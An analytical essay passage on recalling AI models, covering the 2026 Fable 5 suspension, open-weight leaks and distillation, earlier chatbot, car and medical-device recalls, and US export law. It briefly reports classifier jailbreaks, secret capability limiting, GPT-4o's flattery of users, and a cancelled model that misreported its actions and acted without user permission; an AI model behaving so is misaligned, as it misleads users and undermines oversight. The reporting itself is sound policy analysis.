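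To bring the model back, each company in the chain has to restore the access it cut. On 1 July, an engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried Fable 5 on Bedrock a few hours after its return (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Requests through the US route succeeded. Requests through the worldwide route failed with the same "Try your request again" error that customers had seen on 12 June, and a third route still returned an error saying that the model did not exist. Amazon's own list showed the model as active in five regions, up from two before the suspension. So for at least some hours, a customer could have seen Fable 5 listed as active and still been unable to use it.

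### Slowing a model down, or disabling part of it

Much of this disruption comes from stopping everything at once. The milder measures avoid it, but each suits a particular kind of danger.

Rate limits help when the harm depends on volume. A cap of 100 requests an hour would severely hinder someone generating a million scam messages, but would barely affect someone who needs the model to write one working exploit. It would also slow down heavy legitimate users, whose agents may send thousands of requests for a single task. The big advantage of rate limits is that they don't break anything outright. The model's name still resolves, and agents finish late instead of stopping halfway.

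Disabling one function is better when the harm lies in a recognisable kind of request. Fable 5 launched with classifiers that did this, and Anthropic kept the arrangement for Fable 5.1. But it only works if the classifier recognises the dangerous requests. If the model is being recalled because people have learnt to get past the classifier, as Amazon's researchers had, disabling the function again does little until somebody builds a better classifier. Shutting off the whole model doesn't depend on recognising dangerous requests, which is the best argument for it when the developer doesn't yet understand the fault.

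A developer can also restrict a function secretly. Fable 5's technical documentation disclosed that the model would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic said on 11 June that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limit visible (Willison, 2026, quoting Wired). Secrecy has a purpose, since attackers can use a refusal to work out what to change. But an honest researcher who unknowingly gets worse answers will blame the code, the data or themselves, and has no reason to try another model. Few users would accept this as a form of recall, and a developer that did it would make its other notices harder to believe.

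### Copies beyond the developer's reach

All of these measures act on computers that the developer or a cooperating company controls. Some customers run a licensed copy of a closed model on their own machines, perhaps without an internet connection. To recall that copy, the developer must rely on a licence check built in beforehand or ask the customer to delete it, much as a carmaker must wait for owners to bring in their recalled cars.

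Someone who has stolen a model's weights is unlikely to comply with a recall request. Meta's first LLaMA model, intended only for approved researchers, leaked onto file-sharing networks in March 2023, and Meta's takedown requests did not get it back. If someone stole a model's weights before its recall, switching off the official service would leave the thief among the few people still using the model, while defenders would lose access to a tool they might have used in response.

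A model's abilities can also survive in other models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training LLaMA on about 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but this did not affect Alpaca or the examples. A distilled model is usually less capable than the original, so it preserves part of what a recall was meant to remove, and nobody can predict which part.

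In 2024 CNAS proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios. Refusing to renew the authorisation would stop any copy of a model, even a stolen one, wherever it was running. But it would also stop everything else on that chip, and officials would need to know which chips the thief was using. CNAS thinks today's versions of the technology need hardening against tampering, and the scheme works only if every country with access to cutting-edge chips coordinates on it.

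### WizardLM-2

Microsoft's attempt to withdraw WizardLM-2 shows how little time a developer has to recall a model once its weights are public. A team at Microsoft Research Asia released the model in mid-April 2024 (on Monday 15 April according to Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the page of a surviving copy, or on Tuesday according to a report quoted on Slashdot). Within hours, Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face. Android Authority reported that the team apologised on 16 April, saying it was unfamiliar with the current release process and had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing. Under Microsoft's rules, its Deployment Safety Board must approve a model before publication.

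By then several people had downloaded the files and uploaded them again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The deletion led more people to do the same. OctoAI, a company that hosted open models, described Reddit users "clamoring" for a model they presumed was toxic. OctoAI had put WizardLM-2 on its servers just before the withdrawal and kept it there under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". Microsoft had little legal ground for objecting, because it had published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to copy and redistribute it. The surviving copy of the largest version was downloaded 9,808 times in a single month.

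OctoAI also had another firm, Vijil, run the missing toxicity test. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100 on 9,900 prompts, where a higher score means less toxic. Mixtral-8x22B, the French open-weight model from which Microsoft's team had built it, scored 89.46. OctoAI was offering WizardLM-2 to customers, so it had reason to welcome the result, and a toxicity test doesn't measure other risks, such as whether a model will help with weapons. Still, the copies were probably harmless, which was lucky for Microsoft because it could have done nothing more about them if the score had been terrible.

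### What open weights mean for recall

The last real chance to recall an open-weight model comes before its weights are published. Moonshot had that chance during the eleven days when Kimi K3 was available only as a hosted model. A developer that used a similar period for outside testing could still stop a release that went badly.

After an open model is published, a government can still pressure the companies that host it. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many businesses rent them from a cloud company. Google Cloud, for instance, began offering a preview of a DeepSeek model as a managed service in November 2026. If the big cloud companies dropped a dangerous open model, most ordinary companies would lose access to it. Kim told O'Reilly that running a model locally doesn't guarantee access either, because a government might outlaw some models based on where they come from.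 Measures like these work best on people who obey the law, who are mostly not the people a recall is meant to stop.

Open models also limit what recalling a closed model can achieve, because their abilities soon catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thought Kimi K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, puts the gap at 2–3.5 months, down from nearly ten when DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024.

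These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The lag also varies by subject. In May 2026, Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

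Suppose the true lag is four months. If a developer permanently withdraws the leading closed model on the day of its release, the public will be without its abilities for about four months, until an open model matches them. If the developer waits three months, that period falls to one month. After five months, withdrawal no longer keeps the abilities from the public, because anyone can download an open model that has them and strip out its safeguards. With a lag of ten months, withdrawal can keep them unavailable for much longer, but that period still shrinks with every month the closed model stays on sale, while the number of people who depend on the model grows.

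## Earlier recalls of chatbots, cars and medical software

Developers recalled AI models well before June 2026, usually because a model had embarrassed the company or upset its users. Safety regulators had also recalled robotaxis and diagnostic software under laws written for ordinary products, and several countries had blocked particular chatbots within their borders. No government had yet ordered a general-purpose model offline for everybody. The earlier cases still give some idea of how fast a recall can happen, whom it hurts and when a repair would have been enough.

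### Tay and Galactica

In March 2016 Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned partly from the people who talked to it. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it down about 16 hours after launch. A week later the company accidentally switched Tay back on during testing. It flooded its followers with messages until Microsoft took it down permanently.

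Meta closed the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, three days after launching it in November 2022. Scientists had shown that it would write fluent articles with invented facts and references. Researchers could still download the model's weights.

Hardly anyone can have come to depend on a chatbot that was available for only 16 hours or three days, so these recalls did users almost no harm. By 2025, people did depend on ChatGPT, and a recall could harm them.

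### The flattering update of April 2025

When OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter people and encourage bad ideas, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got past the company's checks.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good in isolation. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

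None of OpenAI's tests before launch measured flattery. The company also tried the new version on a small number of users, who liked it, but people generally like being flattered. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the measurable results were good, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

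Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in under five hours, so replacing a model can take longer than removing one. But OpenAI's rollback disrupted users very little, because they got back the version they had been using the week before and nobody had had time to build anything on the faulty one. Recalls rarely go this smoothly. This one did because OpenAI acted within days and had a good version to restore.

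OpenAI then promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when it couldn't quantify them. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on such grounds. CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that the model had failed to meet its safety standards in internal testing. The model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026).

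No developer seems to have recalled a public model over safety since Fable 5 came back in July 2026. The closest recent case is the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which affected users far less than a recall would have. Nobody depended on the model yet, so users lost only an upgrade they had never tried.

### Gemma

In 2025 Google closed one way of accessing Gemma, its family of open-weight models for developers, and left the others open. On 31 October Senator Marsha Blackburn said that Gemma, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, had made up an allegation and links to fake news articles. Google replied that it had never meant Gemma for consumers or for factual questions, as Nusca (2025) reports in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*.

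Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. In a 1 November post quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, the company said that non-developers had been using the site to ask Gemma factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

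Blackburn was not satisfied. In a follow-up letter, excerpted in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she pointed out that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, though the figure probably counts downloads, not people. She also said that Google's main model, Gemini, made nothing up when she asked it the same question, and took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the fault.

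If, as Google said, the problem was that the wrong people were asking Gemma for facts, then closing the page where they asked was sensible and took little from developers. It did not protect people whom Gemma might defame through someone else's app. Blackburn was right about that, but she wanted Google to shut its AI models down until it could control them, which would not have reached the downloaded copies either.

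### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI does not seem to have expected trouble, since it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Over the next six months, OpenAI restored GPT-4o and then removed it again.

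| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT |
| Days later | Brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users |
| Late September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT |
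| 17 February 2026 | Removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version offered to programmers as matching the one in ChatGPT, from the API |

#### Who was attached to it

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both.

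Users who relied on GPT-4o for work had learnt its quirks and built routines around them. One called the model a partner in a creative business and described its removal without notice as a huge blow. Others felt they had lost somebody. They had given the model a name and a character, and didn't think either would survive a change of model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Some credited GPT-4o with getting them through anxiety and depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which gathered comments in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked to be allowed to choose the earlier model again.

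Many posters were angry that nobody had given them a choice. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also included demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai treats these as associations only, but they suggest that leaving GPT-4o in the menu for a few months would have reduced some of the protest while only postponing the grief.

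The posts came from just 381 accounts, and most fitted none of Lai's categories. They are good evidence of what vocal users felt, but not of how common those feelings were among all users.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* has a much wider scope, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, up to the end of March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only about 2% of the posts with interpretable content were mainly about alternatives, perhaps because users found no adequate substitute, or because those who did stopped posting under #Keep4o.

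#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI reversed the August removal within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, or within days according to Lai. In its January retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had used their feedback to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 better personalities, stronger support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. This was the right order. A developer that isn't facing an emergency should find out what people value in the old model and put as much of it as it can into the new one before switching the old one off.

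OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The September change sent some emotional conversations to other models even when the user had picked GPT-4o, so people who used it for comfort lost some access to it months before it was retired. OpenAI regarded part of what these users mourned as a fault, but they could reasonably reply that the company had sold it to them for more than a year.

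OpenAI reported that by January only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. If the base were the 500 million weekly users of April 2025, that would be half a million people. The percentage understates demand, because people on the free plan could not select GPT-4o.

ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would be retired. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some spent that time building their own versions of it. They could do this through the API, where OpenAI had announced no changes. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, and the newest fixed version left dated from November 2024. Businesses that had built their software on that fixed version saw no change, but people trying to rebuild a companion got an older GPT-4o than the one they knew.

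The protest in February 2026 drew more posts per day than the one in August, but OpenAI still retired GPT-4o. The August protest had delayed this by six months. Users who moved to GPT-5.1, one of the models OpenAI had cited as a reason it could retire GPT-4o, soon lost that model too. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

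### Replika, and whether losing a companion does harm

Users of Replika, an AI companion app, had also protested in February 2023, when its makers removed erotic role-play under regulatory pressure. Shortly before, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data. Users kept their companions, and in March, after the protests, the company let those who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

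In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues treated the change as a natural experiment, comparing users' Reddit posts from before and after it, and then ran experiments to test the explanation. Users felt that their companion had become somebody else, and the more strongly they felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In the experiments, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their AI than to their best human friend. A developer can therefore cause grief with an update that it would not consider the removal of a model.

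Because one app's users might be unusual, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 cases from 19 platforms, including ChatGPT, in which a company altered or ended people's relationships with an AI between February 2023 and May 2026. The companion, character or model disappeared in 11 cases, and the company changed or restricted it in the rest. Safety or regulation was a reason in 15 cases, more than any other.

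The researchers had usable Reddit data for 19 of these events. It consisted of about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after. They scored the language for signs of distress and estimated how far the daily level jumped when the change took effect. To allow for wider trends, they used forums that the change should not have affected for comparison, including ones about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

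Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts all rose immediately. The increases tended to be larger when the change weakened what had sustained the relationship. On several measures, they also tended to be larger when the company gave users little help with the transition, such as a way to export their data.

These results probably overstate the average harm. Unless a companion vanished entirely, Do and colleagues included a change only if it had provoked a documented backlash, so changes that bothered few people are missing. They also measured the share of distressed posts on forums rather than tracking individuals. If upset users post more in the week after a change and contented ones don't, that share rises even if nobody is more distressed than they would have been without the change. A two-week window also can't show whether the distress lasts.

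The risk can still be serious for a few people, and they may be the ones a recall is meant to protect. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, came under heavy legal pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In late 2025 it limited under-18s to two hours of conversation a day, then ended their open-ended chats. Later research noted by Do and colleagues found the loss highly distressing for some users. Leaving the chats unchanged also put children at risk, so this distress doesn't show that the ban was wrong. But a developer recalling a companion for safety should plan for distress among the people it cuts off.

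Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that an AI interaction would end, and the difference was clearest among those most attached to it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of companion users' online communities, finds that people who ended the relationship themselves had more closure. It also finds that people who believed the change could be reversed got stuck in cycles of trying to fix it.

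That last finding is a problem for suspensions. Telling users that a model may return is honest and helps businesses plan, but it may keep attached users waiting for it. A developer can at least tell users when to expect its next announcement and let them save their conversations.

### Cars: stopping and repairing

Car regulators have separate tools for taking a dangerous product off the road and for getting it repaired. They used both on Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors.

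On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department also complained that it had not at first seen footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States.

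The recall came only on 7 November, when the driverless cars had already been parked for almost two weeks. The permit suspension had taken them out of use, as most people imagine a recall does. The recall covered 950 cars and repaired them with a software update, so that a car would stay where it was after a crash of this kind.

Cruise had a fix within about five weeks of the crash, but it never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Regulators could be strict partly because few people depended on these cars, and a stranded passenger could call another taxi.

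Tesla's recalls have mostly been repairs from the start. In October 2021 the company sent some owners a test version of its driver-assistance software, and within a day it received reports of false collision warnings. The fault could also make a car brake for no reason. Tesla withdrew the version and sent out a corrected one. According to its recall report to NHTSA, all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had the correction by 29 October. Recalls that require a garage visit fix a much smaller share of cars on average.

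Tesla has also used an update to remove a function. In early 2022 it disabled a feature that let 53,822 cars roll slowly through stop signs, which is illegal. Owners lost that convenience but kept their cars. This is like blocking one kind of request to an AI model while leaving the rest of the model running.

An update may reach every car and still be inadequate. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States, because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The update added warnings and checks, but four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether they were adequate, after crashes in cars that already had the update. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. If Tesla had turned the steering feature off until it had a better fix, drivers would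 have had to steer for themselves, which they were already supposed to be ready to do.

In most car recalls the car stays in use, but carmakers sometimes tell owners to stop driving, as they have for cars with the most dangerous Takata airbags.

### Medical devices with AI

Hospitals, too, can often keep using a recalled product, such as a diagnostic program. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a "correction" as a recall, and a correction can mean adjusting a device, changing its software or rewriting its instructions on site.

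*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 separate recalls, most commonly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more frequent among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning tests of how well the device works on patients. Some of the recalls may not have involved the AI, because "AI-enabled" can describe a scanner with only one AI component.

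It helps when a fault comes to light in the first year, because it has usually had less time to spread and fewer hospitals have reorganised their work around the device. The early timing also suggests that better testing before release would have prevented some of the recalls, much as a test for flattery might have stopped GPT-4o's April update.

Repairing medical software while it stays in use works because its users, like the regulator, want the fault fixed. If a hospital learns that a program misreads one kind of scan, a radiologist can check those scans by hand until the update arrives. Drivers likewise want a faulty brake light fixed. A developer can count on the same cooperation when a chatbot flatters people or invents facts, so a warning and a quick patch will often be enough. After a jailbreak, however, the people exploiting the fault want to keep it, and a public warning reveals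 it to others. Leaving such a model on during repairs is much riskier than leaving a recalled car on the road, provided that the jailbreak gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

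## Whether US export law reaches a hosted model

Regulators used laws written for dangerous products to recall Cruise's robotaxis and faulty diagnostic software. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no such law for AI models, so it used export law, which governs what Americans may send abroad or hand over to foreigners. Export law was an odd fit for Fable 5 because users never received the model.

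Whether the order was legal therefore depends mostly on whether answering a foreigner's question exports the model. Under the law at the time, answering probably didn't count as an export, but the government has a respectable argument that it did, and the order was probably lawful for at least a few of the people it covered.

### From the statute to the letter

Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose purposes and main powers are in *Title 50 § 4811* of the U.S. Code and the section after it. The Act directs the President to control exports of "items" (goods, software and technology). It separately covers some activities of Americans, such as those involving foreign military or intelligence services. The government is supposed to use export controls only as far as necessary and only after considering their effect on the economy.

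Commerce applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security administers. A company normally checks a published control list to find out whether its product needs a licence for a given destination. An is-informed letter, like the one Anthropic received, imposes a licence requirement whether or not the list does.

Such letters are useful when a sensitive shipment is about to leave and a public rule would take months. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader, applying to "any destination worldwide" and any foreigner "wherever located", as quoted in News Times'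 *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

### The two provisions in the letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which concerns emerging technology, and 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which concerns military intelligence.

*Title 50 § 4817* of the U.S. Code lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Congress clearly had letters of this kind in mind. But Commerce can use this power only on technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. The letter came three days after the models' release, which was too soon for a comment period on them, so Commerce would have to argue that it had identified some wider category of technology earlier.

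The Bureau could reply that it doesn't usually have to consult the public about export rules. It relied on a general exemption in the 2018 Act when it changed an unrelated rule in November (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). That exemption may not cover the June letter, because section 4817 has its own comment requirement.

The military-intelligence rule fits even less well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the agency require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence body in a listed country will benefit. The listed countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a group of heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea. The rule defines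 military-intelligence use narrowly, as developing, running or repairing certain kinds of military equipment in support of a body such as Russia's GRU.

A Canadian who used Fable 5 to draft contracts was not helping foreign military intelligence. The government's best answer relies on the word "diversion", which the rule also uses. If Canadian buyers were likely to pass a machine tool on to the GRU, Commerce could reasonably require a licence to send it to Canada. A hosted model could plausibly be diverted too, through a front company or a borrowed account. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. It adds that nobody had ever used this rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

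The risk of diversion might justify an order covering resellers and accounts whose owners Anthropic couldn't identify, but it is a poor reason to cut off Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company knows.

The licensing procedure has the same problem. An applicant under this rule must supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and officials start from a presumption of refusal. Anthropic would have had no such information to supply about the Canadian drafting contracts.

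### Weights, outputs or access

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control when it restricts a model. They reach very different people.

| Object of control | Whom it would reach | How well existing law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone abroad who gets a copy, and foreign staff in the United States who work with the weights directly | Well |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who get answers containing controlled know-how | Arguably, for particular answers |
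| Access to the running model | Every foreign user, whatever they ask | Badly |

Controlling the weights is the most natural use of export law, because whoever has them has the technology. It would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some the company might need in order to fix the fault that alarmed the government. It could also affect a cloud company that wanted to run the model from a data centre abroad, which would require sending the weights there.

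Officials seem to have feared that Fable 5 would give a foreign attacker a working exploit, and controlling the model's outputs addresses that fear more directly. The regulations treat information needed to develop or use a controlled item as technology, and software for cyberattacks can be a controlled item. On this theory, an answer explaining how to build that software could itself be an export, and nobody would have to show that the user had received the model.

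Most answers, however, contain nothing of the kind. A control on outputs would justify blocking dangerous answers, which Fable 5's classifiers already tried to do. To justify a ban on all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would have to show that the classifiers were too weak to rely on. That argument depends on how serious Amazon's finding was, which is disputed, though the published evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the two models but did not mention particular outputs.

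Only a theory that treats access to the model as an export covers everyone the letter covered, and it would also make exporters of many of Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the control could extend to internal tools that pass requests to the model. An American firm might then need a licence before a French employee in its Chicago office could use its own coding assistant.

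The access theory works only if the model is controlled technology, answering a prompt releases that technology, and releasing it to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States.

### Is the model controlled technology?

The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Weights plausibly qualify, because nobody can run the model without them. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and that the letter doesn't identify the item for which these models are supposed to be necessary. (The regulations do list "models" as a form that technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and has nothing to do with AI.)

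The military-intelligence rule applies to any item that falls under the regulations, whether or not it is on a control list, so it doesn't matter much that Fable 5 was on none. The Biden administration had created an entry for model weights, 4E091, in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally deleted the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

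The Commerce Department could still have used the Commerce Control List. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category, 0Y521, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security could publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Every developer would then know which models were covered, and the government would have a harder time singling out one company.

Anthropic could argue that the models fall outside the regulations altogether, because section 734.7 exempts software that has been widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review considers this argument plausible. It would be awkward for Anthropic to make, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but none could download it, and the company's best argument elsewhere is that users never receive the model. A lawyer can argue both positions in the alternative, but each weakens the other. Mythos 5 was not widely disseminated on any reading,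 because only vetted organisations could use it.

The exemption works much better for open-weight models, which anybody can copy. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that these models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain a model once it is published. Export law therefore most affects the models that developers can already recall themselves.

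### Does answering a prompt release it?

This is the weakest step in the government's argument, largely because of Commerce's own statements about cloud services. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that giving somebody remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions since, and the Bureau still had them on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

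The law firm Wiley describes the practical test in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could host sensitive software on a server in the United States and let people abroad use it, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. People used Fable 5 in almost exactly this way. A user in Toronto typed a question, and Anthropic's computers processed it and sent back text that revealed nothing about the model's weights or design.

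The Bureau's explanation of "release" in a 2016 rule supports the same conclusion. It said that briefly seeing an item doesn't necessarily release the technology in it, and that "theoretical or potential access" doesn't either, so something has to reveal the technology to the person.

#### The copying argument

Commerce's best reply is based on distillation. If a foreign laboratory can reproduce some of a model's abilities by training its own model on enough answers, those answers might together count as a release of the technology. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this risk, because it has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have distilled its models. Fear of distillation was reportedly also behind officials' suspicions about a China-linked group. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that because the decision is secret, it is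 hard to tell whether the government was relying on this theory at all.

A Harvard Law Review piece responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. Someone with enough patience can work backwards from object code to something like the source. Yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make that a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a hosted model one.

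The analogy is good, but the exclusion helps only with foreign users inside the United States, because sending object code out of the country has always been an export. For users abroad, the argument has to rest on the cloud opinions. Distillation is also much more practical now than when the Bureau wrote those opinions.

Even so, the copying argument doesn't justify the order that Commerce issued. Training Stanford's Alpaca took about 52,000 answers, and a laboratory copying a far stronger model would presumably need many more. One could reasonably say that selling that many answers to a rival laboratory amounts to handing over technology, but not that helping a Canadian with a contract does. A rule based on distillation would limit volume and target suspicious patterns of use. It would also have little to do with Amazon's jailbreak, because a laboratory can learn a great deal from a model's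 answers without bypassing any safeguards.

#### The broader case for the government

A defender of the order can rely less on the word "release" and more on Congress's purpose. The 2018 Act requires the President to prevent unauthorised transfers of technology to foreigners, and to impose controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction". If a foreign spy can get the benefit of a controlled model by renting it, a law that restricts only copies does not prevent the harm. Loveless (2026), an export attorney, finds the government's case persuasive in a short comment, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, because officials can stop the export before the harm is done and settle the technical merits later.

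The phrase about transactions still refers to "the export, reexport, or in-country transfer of items". It applies whether the export is called a sale, a gift or a joint venture, but there has to be an export first. Urgency is a reason to act fast, but a narrower order could have been issued just as quickly.

The Act also gives Commerce a power better suited to dealing with the spy. Commerce can restrict Americans' activities relating to foreign military and intelligence services, even when no item is exported. It could have tried to use this power to forbid Anthropic from serving the GRU, or anyone the company had reason to think was acting for the GRU, without settling whether a prompt is an export. That would not have achieved Lutnick's reported goal of taking the models offline.

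### Foreigners inside the United States

The deemed-export rule is the least controversial part of the chain. Under section 734.13(b), releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an American company shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Chinese engineer, the law treats this as an export to China.

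The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer can carry a design home in their head. It also has good support in the 2018 Act, which refers to protecting technology from foreigners "in the United States or outside the United States". But the rule applies only if there is a release, so if answering a prompt releases nothing, the user's location and nationality don't matter.

The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for any of Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights directly. Access to weights is probably a release of technology, a view also published in Harvard Law Review. Anthropic's foreign accountants, who could only chat with the model, were in the same legal position as outside users.

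### Could sanctions law have done it instead?

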